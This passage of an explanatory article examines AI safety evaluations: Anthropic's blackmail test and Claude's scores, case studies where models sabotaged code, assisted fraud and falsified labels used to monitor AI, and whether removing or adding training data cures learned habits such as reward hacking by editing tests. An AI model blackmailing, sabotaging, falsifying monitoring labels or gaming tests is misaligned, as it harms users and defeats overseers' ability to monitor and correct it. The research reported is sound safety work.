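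Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5 this is weak evidence, because it had trained on similar scenarios. Later models may also have read about the test, which Anthropic published in 2025, so Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models pre-trained before then. They caution that a score of zero covers only the situations they test, and they do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking. In July 2026 Anthropic published four new case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers.

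### Removing a cause and outweighing one

OpenAI suspected that a single component of its training had caused the habit, and it could remove that component for the next model. Removing it didn't fix models that had already learned the habit. By then the habit had also spread to the SFT data, so the company had to filter that data too. Unlike most traits, creature words are easy to search for.

Anthropic's suspected cause has no such location. Removing it would mean retraining from scratch and deciding which text to leave out. Lermen would weakly favour dropping stories about psychotic AIs, but not essays on why power is useful for almost any goal. He notes that history books teach much the same lesson. A capable model could also work out the strategy itself, just as a good programmer can see that editing the tests makes a program pass.

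Adding text avoids that choice, but the old expectations may still be in the model. They could return where the new data have little influence, such as when the model plays an AI with another name. Even in Opus 4.5, Kutasov and colleagues found a gap between the beliefs the model attributed to Claude and those it gave as its own, which suggests it did not fully identify with the character they had described. Repeating the test with changed names on the repaired models would show whether this affects behaviour.

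Neither account shows what removing the data alone would have done. OpenAI withdrew the prompt, the reward and the data in the same period, so even if a successor model were free of goblins, that would not show which change was responsible. Separating the effects would require one model trained without the reward on unfiltered data and another trained with the reward on filtered data. Anthropic reports no attempt to remove the data behind Claude's behaviour. The nearest evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who compared the effects of removing and adding text in much smaller models.
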